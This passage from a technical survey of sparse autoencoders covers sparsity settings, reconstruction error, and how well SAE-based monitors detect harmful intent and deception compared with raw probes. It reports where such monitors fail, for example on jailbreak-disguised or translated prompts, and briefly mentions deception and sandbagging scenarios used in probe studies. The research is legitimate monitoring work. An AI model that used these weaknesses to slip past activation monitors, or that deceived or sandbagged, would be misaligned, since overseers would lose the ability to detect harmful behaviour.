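They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and on a layer of Llama 3.2 1B. For Llama, the average similarity had a clear minimum. For Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range above that. In both models, the sharp rise began just below an L0 of about 200, and SAEs near that point also did best on a set of more than 100 sparse probing tasks. In layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was at about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100, and they concluded that these SAEs are too sparse.

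The toy models are better evidence for the general warning than for the figure of 200. The measure relies on the true directions being nearly at right angles to each other. But related concepts may have similar directions, in which case the dictionary whose directions are least similar may not be the true one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low, and advise using it alongside other tests when available.

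Sparse probing is also an imperfect check on an SAE's L0. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) points out that a probe can learn its own threshold for each latent, so sparse probing does not penalise latents that are active too often. In synthetic data, atoms still matched the true directions well at high L0, but for most SAE designs, latents switched on and off less accurately once L0 rose past a clear optimum. An L0 that suits a trained probe may be too high for a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a particular latent is active.

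### How reconstruction plots can reject the right dictionary

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew this plot for their 50-factor model and included an SAE with the true dictionary. At every L0 below 11, the trained SAEs had lower error than the true one, even at an L0 of 1 or 2, where their latents bore little resemblance to any factor. In this range, the comparison would therefore lead researchers to reject a training method that recovered the true dictionary.

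Their larger synthetic benchmark, SynthSAEBench, shows the same conflict even when L0 is not deliberately set wrong. Stronger correlations between factors raised the share of variance that SAEs explained but slightly lowered the accuracy of their latents as detectors. Correlations make activations easier to reconstruct from a few blended latents.

The broadest evidence on this mixing in real models comes from SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, and scored each one on eight tests.

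| Test | What it measures | L0 that tends to score best |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation | High |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written description predicts when a latent is active | Low |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents classify a labelled concept | Moderate |
| Absorption | How often other latents take over a word's first letter | High |
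| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one fact about a city, such as its country, and leaves others alone | High |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents removes a bias, such as gender, from a classifier of professions | Moderate |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one class's latents damages only that class's probe | High |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology and spares other subjects | Not reported |

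Good reconstruction did not reliably predict good results on other tests. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven, yet Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight tests at the usual L0 values. ReLU SAEs reconstructed worst, but the widest ones had the best single-latent probing scores of all when their L0 was above 200. Wider SAEs reconstructed better and had latents that were easier to describe, but most designs got worse at keeping concepts separate as they got wider. Karvonen and colleagues still consider good reconstruction necessary, and ReLU SAEs did worse than the other designs on most tests.

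Some of the practical tests have since turned out to be poor measures. Chanin ran versions of three of them on 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data with known factors, and on a perfect SAE for comparison. On standard SCR, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. Standard TPP scores had almost no correlation with how well the atoms matched the true directions. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs scored lower the longer they trained on the versions of both tests that delete 500 latents. SCR and TPP are the two tests of separation that disagreed about the best weights for Matryoshka SAEs.

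Sparse probing did better. Its scores correlated at about 0.5 to 0.9 with how well the atoms matched the true directions, on factors the SAEs could be expected to learn. But sparse probing uses only the encoder. When Chanin shuffled the atoms of a Gemma SAE so that every latent had the wrong direction, the sparse probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the interpretability score did not change, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

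The main evidence for Matryoshka SAEs therefore comes from absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. The broader point about reconstruction is secure because it also holds on synthetic data with known factors.

### Whether one correct L0 exists

The number of active concepts surely differs between a comma and a technical term, so no fixed number can suit every token, which is a particular problem for TopK SAEs. If the five factors in the small toy model were independent, about 32% of inputs would have more than two active, even though the average is two. A TopK SAE with k = 2 would have to leave out at least one factor on each of those inputs, and by the proof above, the true dictionary would then not be a local minimum. To avoid this, k would have to equal the largest number of factors that are ever active together, not the average, which would leave spare latents to fill on inputs with fewer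 active factors.

BatchTopK mostly avoids this conflict because the inputs in a batch share a total limit on active latents. It can still fail, as BatchTopK SAEs did on the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues despite having the correct average L0.

Other designs choose k, the number of active latents, separately for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to estimate a text's complexity from its activation, then converts the estimate into a value of k between a set minimum and maximum. *SoftSAE* (2026) trains the SAE to choose k itself, which takes more compute. Both sensibly use more latents for more complex inputs, but neither result shows that the number chosen equals the number of concepts present. An SAE that learns k by minimising reconstruction error could still mix concepts.

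Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that some latents of a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B were cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others were more mixed. They suspect that the same L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others, because BatchTopK applies one threshold to all of them. JumpReLU SAEs have a separate threshold for each latent, which may explain why they did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing at high L0. In the toy model, their L0 also stayed close to the correct value over a wide range of sparsity penalty strengths.

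The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. For the 50-factor model, an SAE with only 25 latents had its cleanest latents at an L0 of about 7.6 rather than 11. The 7.6 figure is the average number of the 25 most common factors that are active at once. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of the factors that had no latent of their own. An L0 that works for one SAE therefore can't be carried over to a wider or narrower one, and choosing the right L0 does not remove the hedging caused by an SAE being too narrow.

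## Reconstruction error: what the dictionary leaves out

An SAE with too few latents blends some concepts and leaves others out altogether. Whatever the reconstruction lacks goes into the error term, e = x − x̂. Researchers usually report its size as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation. An SAE with an FVU of 0.2 explains 80% of the variance. Both averages cover all tokens and all directions at once, so an SAE can have a low FVU and still miss a particular concept completely.

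### Why training passes over rare concepts

Suppose a concept occurs on a fraction p of tokens with magnitude a, and its direction is at right angles to everything the SAE has learned. Leaving it out adds a² to the squared error on those tokens and nothing elsewhere, so the average cost is

p × a²

Omitting a concept that occurs on one token in a million with a magnitude of 10 adds 0.0001 to the mean squared error. Omitting one that occurs on one token in a hundred with a magnitude of 1 adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. If the SAE has one latent to spare, training uses it for the second concept. The rare concept would need a magnitude of 100 to add as much error.

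If the variance of the activations totals 100, leaving out the rare concept raises the FVU by only one millionth, but on the tokens where the concept occurs, the missing part is as long as an activation's typical distance from the mean. Training on more text of the same kind does not help, because the loss is an average over tokens. A run on 500 million activations would include about 500 that contain the concept, which may be enough to learn its direction, but the latent would still lower the loss more if it were used elsewhere, for instance to split a common concept. Adding texts that contain the concept does help, because it makes the concept more frequent. If the concept occurred at one token in a thousand instead of one in a million, leaving it out would add 0.1 to the average squared error.

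Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found this dependence on frequency in a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet that looked at groups of concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, how often a concept occurred predicted whether an SAE had learned it.

### When one direction dominates the score

FVU can also mislead about common concepts. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation, often at the first token. They help control where the model directs its attention. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the middle layers of ten models and found that a single direction carried 70% to 99.9% of the variance. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly. If its share of the variance is w,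 then

FVU ≈ (1 − w) × FVU of everything else

Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

The problem affects some public SAEs far more than others. In Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, the FVU outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the reported figure. In the original Gemma Scope and in Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, the two figures differed by only 2% to 5%. To correct this, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before encoding and added it back after decoding, which cut the remaining error by 34% for Qwen and by 1% to 5% for the other models.

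Ghosh and colleagues found that good reconstruction takes less data than a stable dictionary. It can also take far less training time. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, for a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the reconstruction error levelled off within 20 passes through the data, while the atoms from different runs kept growing more alike for over 1,000 passes.

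### What the error contains

In 2024, Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark studied the error term itself, which they called "dark matter". They started from a finding by Gao and colleagues that the error of wider and wider SAEs seems to approach a constant above zero. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, Shi and colleagues give their fitted curve as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

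The reconstruction error works out to about 31% for 16,384 latents, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for a million. The 18.6% limit is extrapolated beyond the widths tested.

Engels and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, where massive activations barely affect the FVU. They collected about 247,000 activations and fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them. On the rest, a linear function of the activation predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the squared length of the error. Linear predictions of the error vector itself were less accurate, explaining 15% to 72% of the variance, averaged over the vector's entries. These predictions were worse for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0.

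The error's predictable length makes sense if errors consist largely of missed concepts. Suppose the missed concepts' directions are at right angles to one another, and each concept has its own fixed magnitude s when present. The squared length of the error is then the sum of s² over the missed concepts that are present. A linear probe whose weights are the sum of all these directions, each multiplied by its s, gives the same total.

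The regression on the error vector also corrected for more than shrinkage. Reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation. If the regression corrected only for shrinkage, the similarity would be 1.

Engels and colleagues used these results to divide the error into three parts:

- **Absent features** are the part that shrinks as the SAE gets wider, presumably because wider SAEs learn more concepts.
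- **Linear error** is the part that a linear function of the activation can predict but that, according to the fitted curve, would remain at any width.
- **Nonlinear error** is the part that no linear function of the activation can predict.

As SAE width increased at a fixed L0, nonlinear error remained a roughly constant share of the variance in the middle layers and fell somewhat in other layers. Engels and colleagues suspect that the SAE introduces most of this error through mistakes in the atoms and codes for concepts it has already learned.

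The method was tested on an SAE's outputs, which stood in for real activations because every true direction in them was known. Noise added before encoding represented dense structure in the activations, and noise added after decoding represented the SAE's own mistakes. The method's estimates of these two components had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added. But the method failed on sums of random directions, so its success depends on real activations resembling SAE outputs.

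SAEs trained on the two predicted components of the error also differed modestly. The one trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linearly predictable error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Adding either component back to the reconstruction improved the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to the component's size, so leaving out the nonlinear error also harms the model's predictions.

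Wider SAEs tend to have high reconstruction error on the same tokens as narrower ones. On Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's error on that token. An engineer can therefore use a small SAE to find texts that a larger one will probably also reconstruct poorly.

### Whether SAE errors do unusual harm

Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE errors were more harmful than their size suggested. Replacing GPT-2 small's activations with SAE reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than moving the activations the same distance in random directions. He measured the change by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, reports that Gurnee's SAE reconstructions caused 2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random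 changes, and found a ratio of about 3 in OpenLLaMA-3B. If the comparison is fair, SAEs make systematic errors in directions that matter to the model.

But random directions are a weak baseline. Real activations vary greatly along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a random direction does not favour those along which they vary. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) found that rotating a real GPT-2 activation in a random direction barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Moving it towards another real activation changed the output sooner. They call the region around a real activation where the output barely changes an activation plateau.

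Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that second comparison. A step from an activation x towards another activation y is in the direction y − x, so it partly erases x, and this alone has a large effect. They therefore used the difference between two other activations, taking either real activations or random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

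They tested the new baselines on about 2 million tokens. As Gurnee had found, the reconstructions did more damage than steps in purely random directions. But they generally did about as much damage as steps of the same length along the new directions. The match was close at layer 6 and varied considerably at other layers. Heimersheim has since said he is less confident in the earlier result on sensitive directions.

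On this evidence, SAE errors are not unusually harmful for their size, though the variation between layers is unexplained. Claflin's more recent ratio of 3 does not change this conclusion, because it is relative to the purely random baseline. The errors are still not safe to ignore, even with the new baselines. A model stores information in the differences between real activations, so errors that do as much damage as those differences can change what the model does.

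Claflin also added terms for interactions between latents and trained them together with the SAE. This cut the KL divergence by about 52%, but the linear part of the addition alone cut it by 51%, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that interactions between concepts account for much of the error.

Other evidence suggests that a sum of latents lacks something real activations have. Giglemiani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from SAE latents and found that they did not have plateaus like those around real activations.

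The size of an error is also a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, researchers split the vectors for various concepts into two components, the first of which accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that component for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder. An SAE could therefore explain over 90% of the variance in such vectors while losing the component with most of the effect. The experiment did not test SAE reconstructions, so it does not show that SAEs do lose this component.

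### What keeping the error term preserves

Since x̂ + e = x, adding the error term back to the reconstruction leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore include e as an error node when they trace circuits, which are maps of how latents influence one another and the output. The map then covers the whole computation, but the error node is a dense vector with no description, so any influence that passes through it remains unexplained.

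The influence of error nodes can be large. Shi and colleagues cite a study of an 18-layer model that used transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its activation. With a separate transcoder for each layer, 63% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through at least one error node. With a transcoder that spanned layers, 39% did.

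Much of the improvement probably came from paths getting shorter, from an average of 3.7 steps to 2.3. If each step had a 78% chance of avoiding an error node, a 3.7-step path would avoid them all 40% of the time, and a 2.3-step path 56% of the time. A separate score for individual connections rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

Running the model with x̂ in place of the original activation shows how much the error term matters. The usual score, loss recovered, compares the resulting rise in loss with the rise from setting the activation to zero. Suppose the loss is 2 normally, 3 with the reconstruction and 13 with zeros. The SAE then recovers 10/11 of the loss, or 91%, even though the rise from 2 to 3 divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 2.7.

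### Certifying a reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, developed a statistical certificate for deciding when a reconstruction preserves enough of a model's predictive behaviour. They first run the SAE on a calibration text and list every latent that is among the 64 strongest on some input. They then bound the original model's average loss R on new text:

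R ≤ L + g + Δη + sampling margin

L is the model's measured loss on reconstructions that use only the listed latents. The gap g is the average absolute difference between the model's loss on its own activations and its loss on unrestricted reconstructions. η is the share of test sequences that need an unlisted latent, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits per token for Llama 3 8B.

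The bound holds because the original loss exceeds the loss with unrestricted reconstructions by at most g on average, and restricting the latents changes the loss only on a share η of sequences, by at most Δ each. The margin covers sampling error and shrinks as the number of test sequences grows.

The certificate requires that the model and SAE be fixed in advance, that the test sequences be independent samples of the text of interest, and that the loss be bounded. To bound the loss, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the model's predictions equally with uniform guessing. They count a certificate as informative if the bound is below the loss of uniform guessing alone.

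GPT-2 small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B all passed, with 2,000 to about 5,000 sequences of 32 tokens. The Llama result came from layer 30, and the outcome depended heavily on the layer. In the table, the original model's loss is 5.3 bits per token, and the loss from uniform guessing is 16.97.

| Llama 3 8B layer | Loss with reconstruction (bits) | Top prediction unchanged | Bound with unlimited test data (bits) |
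|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 1% | 26.3 |
| 12 | 12.1 | 15% | 19.3 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36% | 12.5 |
| 24 | 7.9 | 47% | 10.7 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67% | 7.2 |

Layers 4 to 16 would fail certification however much test data was used. Reconstructions in the early layers were less accurate, and the rest of the network amplified their errors more. In GPT-2 small, there was little difference between layers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also limited every SAE to 64 latents, whatever sparsity rule its developers had used, which may have made some reconstructions worse than in normal use.

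An SAE can pass the certificate and still substantially change the model's predictions. The bound adds g to a loss that already includes the damage from reconstruction, so it is roughly the original loss plus twice the damage. A Llama SAE could therefore raise the loss by up to about 5.8 bits and still pass. The layer 20 SAE passes even though it changes the model's top prediction on 64% of tokens. The measured gap in loss is more informative than the certificate. At layer 30 the gap is 0.9 bits, which means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by almost half.

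The certificate also averages over ordinary web text, so, like FVU, it can miss errors on rare concepts. If the reconstruction ruined every prediction on one sequence in a million, the average loss would rise by at most 0.000017 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make a claim only about average predictive behaviour, not about whether individual latents are meaningful.

### Dense, multidimensional and curved concepts

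Some of the error may persist because activations are not entirely sparse combinations of single directions. Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sparse sum of concepts plus a dense component that no small set of directions can represent.

An SAE handles a dense component badly. If the component were Gaussian noise in 2,304 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random atoms would capture only about 0.7% of its squared length, and doubling the width would barely raise that figure. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on Gaussian data for comparison. The exponents that Shi and colleagues report imply that making an SAE ten times wider would reduce the width-dependent error by about 9% on that data and 45% on GPT-2 activations. Real activations clearly have structure that SAEs can learn, but these results do not show how much of the remaining error is dense.

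Even a single direction can take up many latents if it is active on most tokens or has extreme values. Delisle and Tan's TopK SAEs spread one dominant direction over 38 to 106 latents, whose other components cancelled out, although a single latent could have represented it. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations contained part of this direction, leaving almost none to represent anything else.

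These latents almost never matched between training runs, because many combinations reconstruct the direction equally well. On GPT-2, adding a small L1 penalty largely fixed this, since a latent that points only partly along the direction needs a larger value, which the penalty discourages. Among the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage, the share with a match in another run rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

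Some concepts need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in some models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent such a shape. A global representation uses a small group of atoms that together span the space containing the shape. A local representation covers the shape with many atoms, each active on only one part.

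Four atoms pointing up, down, left and right give a global representation of a circle, and any point on it is an exact weighted sum of at most two of them. A local representation places m atoms evenly around the circle and uses only the nearest one. For a point at an angle φ from that atom, the squared error is sin²φ times the squared radius. The average squared error is about 5% of the squared radius with eight atoms and 1.3% with sixteen.

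A tight limit on active latents favours tiling, because tiling needs one active latent per point instead of two. Seven atoms, one for each day of the week, can even give zero error. The SAE then has separate latents for Monday and Tuesday, but none of its atoms shows that the days form a cycle. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found that capturing a shape took far more atoms than the number of dimensions it occupied, which suggests that trained SAEs tend to tile.

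Shi and colleagues point out that a circle lies in an ordinary two-dimensional plane, so these examples don't refute superposition or the idea that models store information in linear subspaces. Curvature alone doesn't make the error permanent either, since more atoms give a finer approximation. For a monitor, the problem is similar to that of a split concept. If a model represented degrees of harmful intent along a curve, a latent chosen from severe cases might not activate on milder ones, even though the SAE as a whole reconstructed both accurately.

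## What a monitor loses when it reads an SAE

A monitor that reads an SAE has no access to the error term, and splitting, absorption and mixing can distort what it does read. To measure the total loss, researchers train an SAE-based detector and a linear probe on raw activations to recognise the same concept from the same labelled texts, then compare the two on new texts. The linear probe usually performs better, by an amount that depends on which part of the SAE the detector reads and how much the new texts differ from the training texts.

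### Four detectors for one concept

Suppose an engineer wants to detect harmful intent. The table lists four possible detectors, from the most restricted to the least.

| Detector | Input | What the next detector can use but this one cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Single latent | One value from the code | Parts of the concept that other latents carry |
| k-sparse probe | At most k values from the code | Information spread over more than k latents |
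| Probe on the reconstruction | x̂ | Whatever the SAE left in the error term |
| Probe on the activation | x | |

Let w be the weights of a linear probe. Its score on the reconstruction, ignoring the probe's constant, is

w · x̂ = w · b + Σ zᵢ(w · dᵢ)

This is a weighted sum of the active latents, where each latent's weight is the inner product of its atom with w. On the raw activation, the same probe scores w · x̂ + w · e, so the two scores differ by w · e, where e is the SAE's reconstruction error. In practice, researchers train a separate probe on the reconstructions, which lets it compensate for regular errors. In the small example with chemistry and harmful intent, the L1 SAE lowered the harmful-intent value from 1 to 0.5. If it lowers the value by 0.5 on every harmful prompt, a lower threshold fixes the problem. The TopK SAE lowered the value to 0, and no threshold can recover it. A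 gap between the last two detectors therefore points to information that the SAE dropped.

If the probe on the reconstruction works but the k-sparse probe fails, the concept is spread over many latents. This comparison is harder to interpret, because a probe with fewer weights also has less room to overfit. If the k-sparse probe works but no single latent does, the concept may have split, a specific latent may have absorbed part of it, or it may never have been a single concept in the model.

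The SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code cannot contain more information than the activation does. A probe trained on the code could still outperform a linear probe trained on the activation. The encoder is nonlinear, so it may separate overlapping concepts that the linear probe confuses. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents might also ignore accidental features of the training texts, which would help it on unfamiliar texts.

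### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of that second hope. They built detectors for harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of a Google model. They counted a prompt as harmful even if it contained a jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's safety training) and the model complied.

The training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used a different set of harmful requests, harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data. The researchers also disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks and made harmful-looking text harmless, for example by asking the model only to count its words. The OOD test used jailbreaks and harmless instructions that did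 not appear in training. There were 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 OOD prompts.

All the detectors read layer 20. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, and the researchers also fine-tuned versions of them on chat conversations. They scored the detectors by AUROC, also called AUC.

The raw linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the OOD prompts. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training set, although the best one from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the probe in some cases. Sparse probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt. The researchers had expected them to beat the raw probe on the OOD set, but they did clearly worse. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half of that gap.

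The next table shows how much the score fell when a linear probe read the SAE's reconstruction instead of the activation.

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Testing only on familiar kinds of prompt would have shown almost no loss. On the out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts, the raw probe misranked about 1 in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, while the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction misranked about 49 in 1,000. The loss is probably larger on OOD prompts because familiar harmful prompts contain many clues, any of which is enough to identify them, while disguised ones contain fewer.

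This is the one part of the study we can attribute to a particular distortion, because the two probes differ only in their access to the error term. The comparison does not show why the information ended up there. Smith and colleagues also added the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data and reset some latents to make room for new concepts, but neither change made a significant difference. This is some evidence against the simplest explanation, that disguised harmful requests are too rare in the SAE's training text for it to learn a latent for them. But the measurements were noisy, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

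### Whether harmful intent is one concept

The error term does not explain why sparse probes transferred badly. Smith and colleagues offer four possible explanations and suspect a mixture of them:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, even in a perfect SAE. What counts as harmful depends partly on the people who wrote the labels.
- It may be a simple function of a few concepts that the SAE has not learned cleanly.
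- The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
- The SAE may represent accidental clues as well as it represents the real ones, which gives a sparse probe no reason to prefer the real ones.

The second explanation covers absorption and mixing, and the third covers missing concepts. The first and fourth can hold even if nothing is wrong with the SAE. Under the first, a raw probe can still succeed because it can add up small contributions from any number of directions.

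Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, similarly objected that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, sparse probes on its latents might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. The experiment therefore tests whether classifiers benefit from relying on a few concepts, rather than whether SAEs find the right ones. A fairer test would let a person inspect the latents and choose which to include or exclude. A DeepMind researcher replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but a large gap implies that the SAE failed to find the right concepts. The researcher added that safety engineers need to detect harmful intent, whatever the reason for the failure.

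Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. The experiment is weak evidence that SAEs misrepresent what the model computes, since nobody knows whether the model has a single direction for harmful intent. The experiment is much stronger evidence that an engineer with labelled prompts should have used the raw probe for this task. The DeepMind team later gave SAE research a lower priority, citing this study and other negative results.

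### Results on 113 other tasks

Any one task could be unusually hard for SAEs, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on SAE latents with probes on raw activations across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They took activations from the last token of each text at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes.

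The comparison imitates an engineer who, for each task, trains five kinds of classifier on raw activations, picks the one with the best validation score, and measures it on test data. The engineer then repeats this with SAE probes added to the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding the option slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can lower the test score when it scores best on the validation data by luck.

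Kantamneni and colleagues then tested the probes on poorer data, where SAE latents might help most because a raw probe has thousands of weights to fit. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes had no average advantage in any of these conditions.

On eight datasets with a shift between training and test texts, the raw probes again did better overall. In one case, the task was to recognise the phrase "living room", and one latent scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. The latent was less active in all 15 other languages they tried than in English, and it was completely inactive in French.

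Feature splitting is the closest match among the known distortions, since the latent covers only the English part of a broader concept. If the SAE has another latent for the French phrase, adding it to the detector would fix the problem. But the model may instead represent the phrase differently in each language at that layer, in which case the latent is accurate and the engineer was wrong to expect it to cover both languages.

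The researchers also ran a version of the test that Marks prefers. For three of the shifted tasks, they had a language model read descriptions of the top eight latents and rank them by relevance, with suspicious ones last. Using only the top-ranked latent instead of all eight raised the OOD score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the scores had fallen. Most of the failure therefore came from relevant latents that stopped working on the new texts, rather than from the probe's use of irrelevant ones.

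Some of the deficit may come from settings that engineers can change. SAE probes improved as L0 rose, and the SAE used for the shifted datasets had an L0 of 114. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded, from smaller models, that most public SAEs are too sparse. Across eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer designs tended to score slightly higher on probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

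### Pooling latents over a whole prompt

SAE detectors work best when they read every token instead of only the last. In max-pooling, the detector takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt and passes those values to a classifier. A latent for a dangerous pathogen then counts even if it was active on only one word near the beginning. Max-pooling does not work well on raw activations, because a single entry of an activation has no clear meaning and taking each entry's maximum separately mixes values from different tokens.

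*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) compared classifiers trained on pooled SAE latents with classifiers trained on raw activations, using prompts about biological weapons. The experiments used a small model and Claude 3 Sonnet, with SAEs trained on extra biology text, and the classifiers were trained on synthetic prompts. On the synthetic test sets, pooled latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better for Sonnet.

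When latents did worse than raw activations, the researchers trained a second classifier on the error term and added its prediction to the first classifier's inputs. This closed the gap, so the missing information was in the error term. A classifier given only the error term did about as well as the other two. Bricken, Marcus and their co-authors suspect that the L1 penalty is responsible, because it shrinks the latents and so leaves a little of every concept in the error term. If so, the error term in these SAEs held remnants of concepts the SAE had learned as well as concepts it had missed.

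The strongest result for SAEs came from prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, where the classifier using SAE latents scored 0.96 and the one using raw activations scored 0.90. This result seems to conflict with the "living room" case, and an OpenAI study gives further reason to doubt it.

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about half a million latents to test detectors for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on pooled SAE latents beat a probe on the last token's raw activations in most of these tests. But among probes with the same score on familiar text, SAE probes did worse than raw probes on new kinds of text in two of four comparisons, most clearly when the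 text changed from English to other languages.

Differences in training data may explain the conflict. For the result on translated prompts, the Anthropic team used an SAE trained on data that was 90% biology text, while OpenAI added no text related to its tasks. The Anthropic result also comes from one dataset on one subject. Together, the studies do not support a general claim that latents transfer better between languages.

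Tillman and Mossing also pooled the encoder's outputs before the step that sets most of them to zero, and the classifier did equally well. The gains therefore seem to come more from the encoder's directions and the pooling than from sparsity.

A better baseline removes much of the advantage. On 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat raw probes on 2.2% of tasks when both read the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probe could pool. They then added a raw probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Its score is

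Σₜ αₜ(v · xₜ)

where xₜ is the activation at token t, v is an ordinary probe direction, and the weights αₜ add up to one and depend on a second learned direction. With this probe among the options, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. Neither the Anthropic nor the OpenAI comparison included a baseline of this kind.

### Deception, where raw probes also struggle

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also compared SAE probes with raw probes. According to Smith and colleagues, the raw probes were better at detecting deception. This comparison does not identify a particular distortion, because it cannot distinguish a missing concept from one that was split or absorbed.

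Studies from 2026 show that the near-perfect transfer in DeepMind's test is not typical of raw probes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations during role-play in which the model sometimes deceived. The probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading scenarios and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Probes trained on the test scenarios scored 0.87 to 0.95, so the information was present in the activations, but the original probe had learned the wrong direction.

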